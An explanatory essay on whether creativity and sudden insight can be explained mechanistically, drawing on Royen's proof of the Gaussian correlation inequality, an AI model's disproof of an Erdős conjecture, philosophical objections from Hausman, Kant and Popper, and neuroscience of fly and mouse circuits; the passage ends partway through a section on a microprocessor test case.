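# Can creativity and sudden insight be explained mechanistically, in brains or in neural networks?

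## What creativity, insight and mechanistic explanation mean

Creativity is the production of something both new and valuable, such as a theorem, a recipe or a line of verse. Insight is narrower and means solving a problem by suddenly seeing it differently. Psychologists and neuroscientists study both in people. Computer scientists now ask similar questions about artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, which also produce new proofs, pictures and poems. A mechanistic explanation of a new idea would describe which parts of the brain or network produced it, what each part did, and how the parts worked together to produce it. Researchers disagree about how close anyone is to such an explanation, and some philosophers have argued that creativity cannot be explained this way.

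### Two new ideas

*A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (Quanta Magazine, 2017) reports that Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician aged 67, saw how to prove the Gaussian correlation inequality while brushing his teeth on the morning of 17 July 2014. Specialists had failed for decades to prove the conjecture, which dates from the 1950s. Suppose darts scatter in a bell curve around a target, and two symmetrical convex shapes are centred on it. According to the conjecture, the chance of a dart landing in both shapes is at least the chance of it landing in one multiplied by the chance of it landing in the other.

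Royen had found that he could extend the conjecture to gamma distributions, which he had worked with for years. His proof uses a function that depends on how strongly the variables correlate. The function equals the product of the separate probabilities at zero correlation and the joint probability at full correlation. He therefore only had to show that it rises in between, which it does if its derivative is positive. He knew a classic way to transform the function into a simpler one. At the sink he recognised that the derivative of the transformed function equalled the transform of the original derivative. He could easily show that the original derivative was positive, and he had a draft of the proof by evening.

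Royen credited his idea to an angel, his poetic name for "the mysteries of our neurons". Loren Pitt, a mathematician who had been trying to solve the same problem since 1973, told Quanta Magazine that Royen had formulas Pitt lacked, and that Pitt had perhaps been too attached to thinking about the problem geometrically. This helps to explain why Royen succeeded and Pitt did not, but it does not explain what happened in Royen's brain at the sink, or why it happened that morning and not a week earlier.

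The machine case dates from 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A rescaled square grid gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*, which grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed positive δ and infinitely many values of *n*. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more elaborate number systems from algebraic number theory.

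*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), simplifies the proof and comments on it. It quotes the model's reasoning trace, the text that such a model writes before its answer, where it turns to the decisive idea: "Number fields deserve a closer look." Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, writes that to find the disproof first, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise the old construction to other number fields, and know enough class field theory to finish. The model met all of these conditions. Like Pitt's remark about formulas, they explain who could have had the idea, but they don't identify any part of the network or any computation that produced it. The trace can't be assumed to supply that explanation either, because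 Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, allows that a good deal of "actual thought" may go on behind each step of it.

### Creativity

Psychologists so widely define creativity as novelty plus value that they call this the standard definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Philosophers dispute it more. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird hold that something may be creative even if it is no good for anything, such as an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. Others add conditions, such as Berys Gaut's requirement that an agent made the thing, which rules out snowflakes. The two-part definition is more practical than Gaut's because a researcher can apply it to a network's output without first deciding whether the network is an agent.

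In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden also requires creative ideas to be surprising, and she separates two meanings of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to its maker, and H-creative if it is new in all of human history. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, her remark needs psychological explanation as much as Shakespeare's does. Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) compares studying creativity to studying tennis, where one must understand how an ordinary player manages at the municipal courts before one can understand Wimbledon champions. Laboratory work on puzzles relies on the same assumption, because puzzles would reveal little about Royen if great discoveries used processes that everyday thinking lacks.

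Whether an idea is "new to its maker" is harder to establish for a network, because the idea may be somewhere in the enormous amount of text or images it was trained on. The Erdős disproof avoids this difficulty because no one had published the result.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Shakespeare, for example, linked sleep with knitting, which works because both mend something. *Exploring* means finding something new within a conceptual space, her term for a style of thinking with its own rules, such as chess, the limerick or a branch of chemistry. The rules always allowed the idea, but nobody had noticed it. *Transforming* changes the rules themselves. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich Kekulé dropped that constraint and proposed that benzene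 was a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry. Boden admits that the border between exploring and transforming is not sharp, since even a trivial rule change allows structures that were impossible before.

Royen's proof looks like exploration of a space he knew unusually well. The disproof is harder to classify. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model's mathematical tools were not novel, though their use on this problem appears to be, which suggests combination. But Bloom sees the construction as a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's own, which is closer to exploration. Boden's types help sort achievements and suggest what sort of process to look for, but they do not identify the process.

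### Insight

A gardener has to plant four trees so that all are the same distance from one another. Most people picture flat ground, where the task is impossible. The answer is to plant one tree on a small hill or in a ditch. *Tulving’s (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* uses this puzzle and another, in which 27 animals must be put into four pens with an odd number in each. This is possible only if one pen encloses another.

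Many psychologists explain such solutions by representational change, a reorganisation of how the solver represents the problem. In the theory summarised in *Intuition and Insight*, prior knowledge leads solvers to impose constraints on themselves (here, that the ground is level). Their attempts fail until they reach an impasse, which they escape by changing the representation. *Restructuring processes and Aha! experiences in insight problem solving* (Wiley and Danek, 2024) describes a line of research that treats this restructuring as the defining feature of insight.

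In ordinary use, though, "insight" covers an abrupt improvement in behaviour and a feeling as well as the inner change. The feeling is the "aha", which *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning* defines as sudden, unexpected comprehension that comes easily, usually with pleasure and with complete confidence in the answer. Experimenters measure suddenness by asking people to rate, as they work, how "warm" (close to a solution) they are. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* recounts that the ratings climb gradually in algebra problems, but in classic insight problems they stay low and jump just before the end. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles Solved With in Contrast to Without Aha! Experience* finds that the jump is also steeper for riddles that people solve with an aha than for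 those they solve without one. So the behaviour, the feeling and the inner change often occur together.

They don't always occur together. A thief who tries every combination of a padlock in order fails hundreds of times and then suddenly succeeds, without seeing the problem in a new way. The feeling can also occur alone. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* reviews studies in which people reported an aha for wrong answers, for problems that needed no restructuring, and for solutions that the experimenter had shown them. Conversely, *Cognitive conflict and restructuring* (Danek and Flanagin, 2019) cites a study in which people solved classic insight problems, including the nine-dot puzzle, without any aha.

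Representational change need not be abrupt either. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, call the evidence for sudden restructuring inconclusive. They quote the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson's conjecture that complete solutions only seem to appear suddenly, because people cannot observe their own thinking. In *Deconstructing Insight*, a study of brain waves during problem solving, people rated how suddenly each solution came and how much they had restructured the problem. The two ratings were negatively correlated (−0.39), and 55.6% of the solutions that people reached without a hint combined high suddenness with little restructuring, compared with 25% expected by chance. One reason may be that people called an answer sudden when it was obvious at first sight. The result relies on people's reports of their own thinking, which Ohlsson distrusts,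 but it is still a reason not to treat a report of suddenness as a measure of representational change.

Royen's account is good evidence that he had the feeling of insight and that what he could do changed rapidly. It suggests a change in representation but doesn't measure one. In an artificial network, researchers can measure behaviour and internal changes, but they have no agreed test for a feeling. Insight and creativity overlap only partly, since people also solve old puzzles by insight and work out new ideas step by step. However, *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* notes that aha moments also occur when people generate ideas without a set problem.

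### Mechanism

The most cited definition of a mechanism comes from the philosophers of science Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000). *Thinking About Mechanisms* defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end. Its main example is the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing that cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. Organisation matters too, because the molecules would not reach the second cell if the cells were far apart. An explanation that runs from A to B to C has a gap if nobody can say what activity takes A to B.

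The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* presents this definition alongside rivals such as that of Stuart Glennan, who defines a mechanism as a complex system whose parts interact. For creativity, the differences in wording matter less than the limited scope of the account by Machamer and colleagues, who analysed neurobiology and molecular biology and left open whether the same account fits cognition.

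The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels of analysis for connecting thought with its physical basis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) restate them in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can compute the same sums, but the calculator works in binary using transistors, while the child carries digits in tens using a brain and a hand. An explanation can therefore be complete at one level and missing at another. "Royen restructured the problem" is a very sketchy claim at the algorithmic level, while a brain scan starts from the implementation.

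### What researchers can observe in brains and networks

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the magnetic change that occurs when oxygen-rich blood flows to a region where neurons have become more active. The image is made of blocks a few millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. It lags several seconds behind their activity, so a one-second aha moment blurs into what came before and after. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the summed voltage of many neurons acting in step. It tracks events to the millisecond but locates them poorly, because the skull smears the signal. Electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons, though only a tiny fraction of the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Surgeons place them in people almost solely for medical reasons, such as finding where epileptic seizures begin.

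An artificial neural network is a large calculation made up of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results along with one more adjustable number, and applies a fixed rule to the total. Its output, called its activation, is *a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is the extra number, and *f* is the rule, which may be as simple as turning negative numbers into zero. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs the network on examples, computes the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Engineers call this gradient descent. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input. A change of representation could therefore happen in the weights, over weeks of training, or in the activations, while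 the network works on a single problem.

No one designs the procedure that a trained network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, repeat any run and change any number, yet still not understand how the network does its task. In Marr's terms, they know the implementation almost completely but not the algorithm. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the algorithm by explaining a network's behaviour through its internal representations and computations.

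### Five questions for a mechanistic claim

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty decades earlier, with far poorer access to the systems they studied. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the two fields and derive principles that can be summarized as five questions: which parts to study, whether the system uses the information researchers find there, what each part does, how the parts fit together, and what stays the same in other cases. The method of measurement affects every answer, so it is also part of the evidence.

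One of their examples, a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues, is simple enough to illustrate all five. A mouse has to wait before it makes a movement. During the delay, the activity of neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, on both sides of the brain, predicts which movement will follow.

Choosing the parts involves a hypothesis about where the plan lies, which might be in individual neurons, in the joint activity of many neurons on one side, or in the two sides together. Recording one cell at a time could miss it. In another region, the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read out facts about the task from the population after excluding every cell that was selective by itself.

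Reading out information in this way is called decoding, and it does not show that the brain uses the information. Experimenters can decode the category of an object a person sees from many brain areas, but only some of those signals predict how the person categorises it. To show that the mouse uses its preparatory activity, an experimenter must intervene, for instance by silencing the neurons, and check whether the movement changes.

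If it does, the region might hold the plan, or it might only supply input that other regions need to work properly. Work on zebra finches shows that the second possibility is real. Silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. Hu and colleagues conclude that the sudden silencing upsets circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song is a poor guide to what the region does. Anyone who claims that the mouse's neurons hold a plan therefore has to predict not just damage but also which activity should change, when it should change, and what should stay the same.

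Li's experiment shows how the parts fit together. The team briefly silenced one side, which disrupted its activity, but the activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the delay ended. Each side seems able to maintain the plan alone and to restore the other through the connections between them.

Further experiments are needed to find out whether the same arrangement holds for other tasks or in other animals. The arrangement could stay the same even if the particular neurons differed. Interpretability researchers have seen something similar in language models. The algorithm of a circuit (a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation) stayed fairly constant across training and model size, although different components came to implement it.

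By this standard, a difference in brain scans between solutions with and without an aha moment helps researchers choose where to look, but it does not answer the other four questions.

### Explaining a kind and explaining a single act

Mechanisms, as Machamer and colleagues define them, are regular, meaning that they work in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. They therefore best explain kinds of events rather than single events. Li's experiment is about how mice hold a plan in mind, and nobody expects it to show why one mouse made a mistake on a particular trial. Creative acts also come in kinds, such as solving a puzzle by dropping a constraint the solver had not noticed. Researchers can give the same puzzle to hundreds of people and look for what the solutions have in common.

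Why did the idea come to Royen on 17 July? Explaining a single act like this requires knowing both the general mechanism of insight and the state of his brain that morning, including the effects of forty years of work in statistics. Nobody recorded that state, and it can't be observed now. The question may well stay unanswered even if neuroscientists come to explain insight in general very well, but that would not be evidence that anything other than neurons produced the idea.

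The Erdős disproof is different in this respect. OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of computing to measure how often they succeeded. With the saved weights, the exact input and the random choices, an engineer could in principle reproduce the original run and inspect the activations at the point where the trace turns to number fields. The five questions would then apply to whatever the engineer found there. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model was not available to the public, so for now only OpenAI can try this.

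## Arguments that creativity cannot be explained by mechanism

The lack of any record of Royen's brain state at the sink is a practical obstacle to explaining his idea. Some philosophers have argued that no such record would help, because causal explanation cannot capture creativity at all. In Plato's *Ion*, Socrates holds that good poets compose while a god possesses them. If that were literally true, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, science could not explain poetry, since scientists investigate only natural causes. Later arguments against causal explanation do not rely on a god.

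### Hausman and the argument from novelty

The philosopher Carl Hausman makes the most sweeping argument, in *A Discourse on Novelty and Creation* (1985). Hausman argues that explaining something causally means deriving it from earlier conditions. If those conditions are enough to derive it, they already contained it, so it is not truly new. Since creative products are truly new, no causal explanation can account for them. If the argument worked, it would rule out explaining kinds of creative acts as well as single ones, because it applies to every creative product and every cause. Hausman still tried to understand creativity, but through a theory of metaphor instead of through causes.

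The weak premise is that whatever follows from earlier conditions was already contained in them. An acorn, soil and weather may determine an oak, but there is no oak until one grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same point about determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Even if determinism is true and someone could in principle predict a new kind of thing, that thing is still new to the world when it appears.

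Hausman's argument requires a stronger kind of novelty than this. *Creativity naturalized* (2009), by the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, separates four kinds of novelty, including Boden's two and metaphysical novelty, which no earlier event could explain even in principle. Only metaphysical novelty conflicts with causal explanation, and it would require something like a miracle. People who call a recipe or a theorem creative do not usually mean that it is new in this sense.

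Kronfeldner (2017) argues in *Explaining creativity* that creativity excludes only certain causes. A creative idea must be partly independent of any original its maker might have copied, and partly independent of the maker's existing knowledge and routines. Newton's calculus was creative even though Leibniz also invented calculus, because Newton did not copy it from him. Similarly, an imaginary demon who knew the whole state of the world and foresaw every theorem would make Royen less original only if it had told him the proof.

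Kronfeldner illustrates this kind of independence with Kekulé, who reported that he discovered benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Historians doubt the report, but Kronfeldner uses it only as an illustration. Kekulé had studied architecture, which may have trained his visual imagination, and he might have seen snakes at a zoo. Such influences would have helped cause his idea, even though they had nothing to do with benzene.

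Kronfeldner also poses a dilemma for the view that being creative simply means being free of causal determination. If nobody has this freedom, nobody is creative. If people have it, presumably they all have it equally, and someone casting a vote is as creative as Homer. Hausman could reply that freedom from causes is necessary for creativity but not sufficient, so the voter need not be as creative as Homer. But he would still need a reason to think it necessary, since independence from copying and routine already distinguishes creative work from other work.

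Appealing to a creative mind outside the mechanism does not help either, because someone must then explain how that mind creates, which is the original problem in a harder form. The psychologist B. F. Skinner made this reply to the writer Arthur Koestler in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*.

### Kant and the rule that genius cannot state

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant defines genius as a talent for producing things for which no definite rule can be given. He restricts it to the fine arts. He argues that Newton could lay out every step from elementary geometry to his greatest discoveries for others to follow, but Homer could not show how his ideas came together, because he "does not himself know, and so cannot teach others".

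Later readers have often taken Kant to imply that creativity is inexplicable, though he was not writing about brain science. That conclusion requires an added premise, that if a process works by mechanism, the person in whom it happens can state the rule it follows. This is false of most of what bodies do. People digest food without knowing how, and physiologists can explain digestion. An explanation also doesn't have to serve as instructions. Zoologists can explain how a bat finds its way by echoes without enabling anyone to do the same.

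*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) makes the gap in the argument clear by distinguishing rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. A person can consciously follow a rule of conduct, while a law of behaviour applies to the person's body whether or not anyone knows it. Even if Homer had no rule of conduct for writing the *Iliad*, his brain may still have obeyed laws of behaviour throughout.

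Turing adds that failing to find such laws is poor evidence that there are none. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number. An observer who saw only the numbers might wrongly conclude that no rule connected them.

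Kant's contrast between Homer and Newton is also doubtful. *Kant’s Conception of Genius and the Boundary between Art and Science* argues that Newton passes Kant's own test for genius, because he could justify his argument for gravitation but had no rule for discovering it. Similarly, any competent statistician can follow Royen's proof, but it does not show how he came to see that the two derivatives matched. Kant's observation is therefore about what creators can report and teach, in science as well as in art. It gives us a reason not to rely on their reports to explain the mechanism behind either a single idea or a whole kind of idea.

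Arthur Schopenhauer went further than Kant. He held that genius is the ability to consider things independently of the principle of sufficient reason, the principle that every fact has a complete explanation. But someone who looks at a landscape without thinking about what caused it is still doing something that has causes. Concluding that genius is uncaused would again require Hausman's premise.

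### Lovelace, Turing and the Game of Life

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In one note, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warns against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers and writes that it cannot originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". People who use this remark against machines in general argue that a machine's output has a full explanation and so is not new. Hausman argues in the opposite direction, that creative work is new and so has no causal explanation. Both arguments assume that nothing can be both new and explained.

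Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machine she had evidence about, without showing that every machine must be like it. He then considered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what to expect or had done so carelessly. He attributed the objection to the false assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

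A critic might say that the surprise comes from a creative act in Turing's mind, so the machine deserves no credit. Turing replied that being surprised takes such an act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. This is fair, but it does not show that a machine is creative, since a misprinted railway timetable can also surprise people. His discussion of learning machines is a stronger reply to Lovelace. He proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, so that nobody would have to write the adult's rules. Engineers now train neural networks in much the same way, without designing the procedure that the network ends up using.

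The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and Martin Gardner made famous in 1970, illustrates the gap between knowing a rule and knowing its results. The game involves no chance or hidden information. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours. At each step a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

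Conway invented the rules of the Game of Life, but he wrongly conjectured that no finite pattern could keep growing forever. He offered 50 dollars to anyone who settled the matter, and before the end of 1970 a group at MIT led by Bill Gosper had found a pattern that does. Every 30 steps, forever, it sends out a "glider", a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Mathematicians later showed that patterns in the game can carry out any computation a computer can. It follows from a theorem of Turing's that there is no general method for determining whether any given starting pattern will eventually die out.

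Two short rules and a starting position nevertheless completely explain every step of Gosper's pattern. So an outcome can be new to everyone, unforeseen even by the person who wrote the rules, and still be fully mechanical. That refutes the premise that Hausman and Lovelace's followers share. The game itself is not a model of creativity, because it has no means of selecting a glider gun as worth having. Gosper's group made that selection. Image generators come closer, since they can produce pictures unlike any in their training data.

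### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its next stages. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. He considered this a refutation of historicism "for strictly logical reasons" (quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*).

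The premise about future knowledge is the one that matters for creativity, and it is plausible when the prediction has to include an idea's content. Anyone who predicted Royen's proof in full in June 2014 would have had to write it out, and so would have had the proof in June. Witt (2009) likewise holds, in a paper on economic change called *Propositions about novelty*, that nobody can anticipate the informational content of a novelty. A perfect simulation of Royen's brain would not avoid this problem, because whoever ran it would get the proof before Royen did.

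Popper's argument limits only prediction. Geologists explain earthquakes that they could not forecast, and a psychologist may be able to explain an idea after it has occurred. The argument also leaves room for general predictions, such as that a certain hint will help more people solve the puzzle of the four trees. It does not apply to individual solutions in the laboratory when the experimenter already knows the answer and can try to predict from someone's brain activity whether and when that person will find it.

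John Hospers was pessimistic about explaining creativity because it is so complex. He argued that it occurs in art, medicine, business and sport, and that even a long description of one masterpiece leaves much out. But physiologists can explain the movements of both surgeons and tennis players, even though these differ greatly and no description of a serve is complete. Kronfeldner compares creativity to the weather, where complexity slowed science down but didn't stop it.

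### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed the best-known naturalistic account of how new ideas arise, *blind variation and selective retention*. On this account, a person produces candidate ideas without knowing which will work, then keeps those that pass some test. Campbell thought that the blindness followed from the meaning of discovery: "in going beyond what is already known, one cannot but go blindly". Plato had raised a similar puzzle in the *Meno*, that people cannot search for what they already know, or for what they don't know, because in the second case they would not know what to look for.

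One objection is that people do not guess blindly. Royen tried methods he had learned over decades of work, and this knowledge made him more likely to try something useful. Kronfeldner shows that the strength of this objection depends on what "blind" means.

Biologists call a variation undirected if the environment that favours it does not make it more likely to occur. Tall trees favour giraffes with long necks, but they do not make mutations for long necks more frequent. The knowledge people use to judge ideas, however, also influences which ideas they have, so the blind-variation account is wrong about people if "blind" means undirected. If "blind" means only that nothing guarantees a new idea will be right, the account is correct, but in Kronfeldner's view it explains nothing. It only restates that creative people lack foresight and make mistakes, just as saying that opium has the power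 to induce sleep only restates that it makes people sleepy.

Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who did most to develop Campbell's proposal, gave a more substantial account in 1988 and 1995. He proposed that an unconscious process forms chance configurations of ideas beneath apparently guided thought. If such a process exists, his account would be a real causal explanation. Kronfeldner objects that the process is hard to test because it is so well hidden, and that the indirect evidence seems to count against it, though she allows that the evidence could change.

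Simonton has since dropped the comparison with Darwin as misleading, and now treats blindness as a matter of degree. A process is blind to the extent that the creator's prior knowledge of an idea's usefulness does not guide it. Solving an equation with the quadratic formula is highly sighted, because anyone who applies the formula correctly knows it will give the answer. Letting the mind wander is relatively blind. This version of the theory fits Royen's search, which was guided but not guaranteed to succeed. However, it no longer singles out one mechanism, since many different processes could be blind to the same degree.

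Kronfeldner's charge of triviality seems too harsh in one respect. Variation and selection show how useful results can arise without anyone foreseeing them, which directly answers the claim that new things must come from nowhere or from a mind that already has them. But the account leaves most of the mechanism unspecified, including which parts of a brain produce the candidates, what those parts do, and how the candidates are tested.

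Kronfeldner prefers to fill the gaps with ordinary processes such as memory, mental imagery, analogy and the dropping of constraints. These interact quickly and partly outside awareness, which would explain why people cannot reconstruct how an idea came to them. She sees no reason for a special creative process to have evolved if a combination of ordinary ones would do. But she concedes that it is still hard to explain how they combine to produce a creative idea.

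Experiments are needed to determine whether creativity involves a special process, and how strongly knowledge steers the production of ideas before anyone judges them. Two people, or a person and a network, might reach the same idea by different processes, so researchers have to observe what happens between the problem and the idea, and intervene in it. For people, that depends on how well neuroscientists can trace any thought, creative or not, to the activity of neurons.

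## How far neuroscience has traced thought to mechanism

The best mechanistic explanations in neuroscience are of simple behavior in small animals, and nobody has explained a human thought in comparable detail. Neuroscientists can describe in some detail how a fruit fly keeps track of the direction it is facing, and how a mouse remembers for a second or two which way to lick. In both cases the brain holds information that the senses no longer supply, which is one ingredient of thinking.

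### The fly's compass

A walking fly keeps track of its heading, even in the dark, using E-PG neurons, which divide a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of its brain into 16 wedges. At any moment the neurons in one part of the ring are active, and this "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Theorists had proposed such a circuit, called a ring attractor, decades before anyone observed this activity in flies. Neurons in a ring attractor excite their neighbours, which keeps the bump going, and inhibit the rest of the ring, which prevents a second bump from forming.

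Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested whether the bump that follows the fly's heading is only a copy of something other neurons compute. They engineered flies whose E-PG neurons responded to laser light, then used the laser to create an artificial bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump faded and disappeared. When they switched the laser off, the artificial bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to nearby positions. The circuit would not have maintained this false heading if its neurons were only copying a result from elsewhere.

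The slow drift also counted against a simpler circuit in which the most active group of neurons shuts down all the others, because bumps in that circuit would sometimes vanish and reappear far away. Kim and colleagues then compared two kinds of ring attractor, one in which neurons excite only close neighbours and one in which their influence spreads around the whole ring. If the influence is widespread, making the bump jump 180° should take a stronger stimulus than making it jump 90°. The laser power needed was about the same for both jumps, as the local version predicts.

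The compass also has to turn when the fly does. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found a likely mechanism in the anatomy. Another population, the P-EN neurons, receives the bump from the E-PG neurons and sends it back to the ring slightly displaced, clockwise from the left side and counter-clockwise from the right. If a turn excites one side more than the other, the bump should slide around the ring. Recordings from walking flies confirmed that the two sides respond to turns in opposite directions, and blocking the P-EN neurons' output altered E-PG activity.

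The fly steers by this compass. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, researchers stimulated P-EN neurons to make the bump jump while a fly was walking straight. The fly typically made a compensating turn soon afterwards, and in 40% of trials the turn brought the bump back to where it had been.

*In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (Simons Foundation, 2017) quotes Vivek Jayaraman, a senior author of both 2017 papers, calling the circuit the "clearest, cleanest example" of a neural ring attractor. Mammals also have neurons that track heading, but *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between them.

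### The mouse's plan

In Nuo Li and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, mice held a plan for a movement in the anterior lateral motor cortex. In this kind of task, a pole touches the mouse's whiskers in one of two positions. After a delay, the mouse licks left or right, depending on the pole's position, to get a drop of water.

Hu and colleagues list three ways in which the two sides might hold the plan. Each side might depend only on its own continuing activity, in which case briefly silencing one side should erase its plan for good. Neither side might be able to work without the other, in which case silencing one should ruin the plan on both. Or both might hold copies. Li's team saw recovery after silencing one side but not after silencing both, which fits two copies that can repair each other. When the team cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres,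 each side could still maintain its activity.

Later work showed that this arrangement varies between animals. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, silenced one side while recording from both in 39 mice. In many mice, each side kept the plan while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left side erased the plan on the right, while silencing the right barely affected the left. The pole had touched the right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When the team trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right side became dominant. Mice whose sides could work independently recovered best from the silencing.

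The plan also involves the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that exchanges signals with the same cortical area. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* shows that briefly disturbing the colliculus can bias the cortical activity for the rest of the delay.

This is a good explanation of how a mouse keeps a plan, but the mouse only had to choose between two licks the experimenters had taught it. Someone solving the four trees puzzle has to think of an option nobody has offered.

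### Wiring maps

Explanations like these depend on knowing which neurons connect to which. To make a complete wiring map, or connectome, researchers cut a brain into thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. The first, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in 2025.

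In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. No one has mapped a whole mouse brain at this level of detail. Before slicing the sample, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the living mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a neuron responded to with what it was connected to.

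Researchers learned a lot about the fly's compass from its wiring. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* traced the loops between E-PG and P-EN neurons, including the displacement that moves the bump of activity. But the researchers already had a theory of ring attractors and recordings of the bump, so they knew what to look for.

Even a perfect list of connections can leave open what a circuit does. In Noorman and colleagues' model of the compass, the strength of the connection between neurons *j* and *k*, which prefer the headings θ*ⱼ* and θ*ₖ*, is

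*W*ⱼₖ = *J*ᵢ + *J*ₑ cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

Here *J*ᵢ sets the inhibition that every neuron receives, and *J*ₑ sets how strongly neurons with similar headings excite one another. In a ring of six neurons with *J*ₑ = 4, the bump can rest at any heading, so the circuit works as an accurate compass. With *J*ₑ = 3, Noorman and colleagues found that the bump slides towards one of a few fixed headings and does not follow slow turns. The same neurons are connected in both cases. A microscope image shows the number and size of synapses, which are a rough guide to their strength, but not how each neuron converts its inputs into output. This is one reason biologists still cannot work out the worm's behaviour from its map alone, four decades after they obtained it.

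### A microprocessor as a test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and early games consoles. The question was whether those methods would reveal how a brain works if researchers had unlimited data. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip, mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written an exact simulation of it. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulation and recorded every transistor as the games started up.

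An engineer would explain the chip as a repeating cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to a unit that adds them. The question was whether the standard methods would lead to this explanation.

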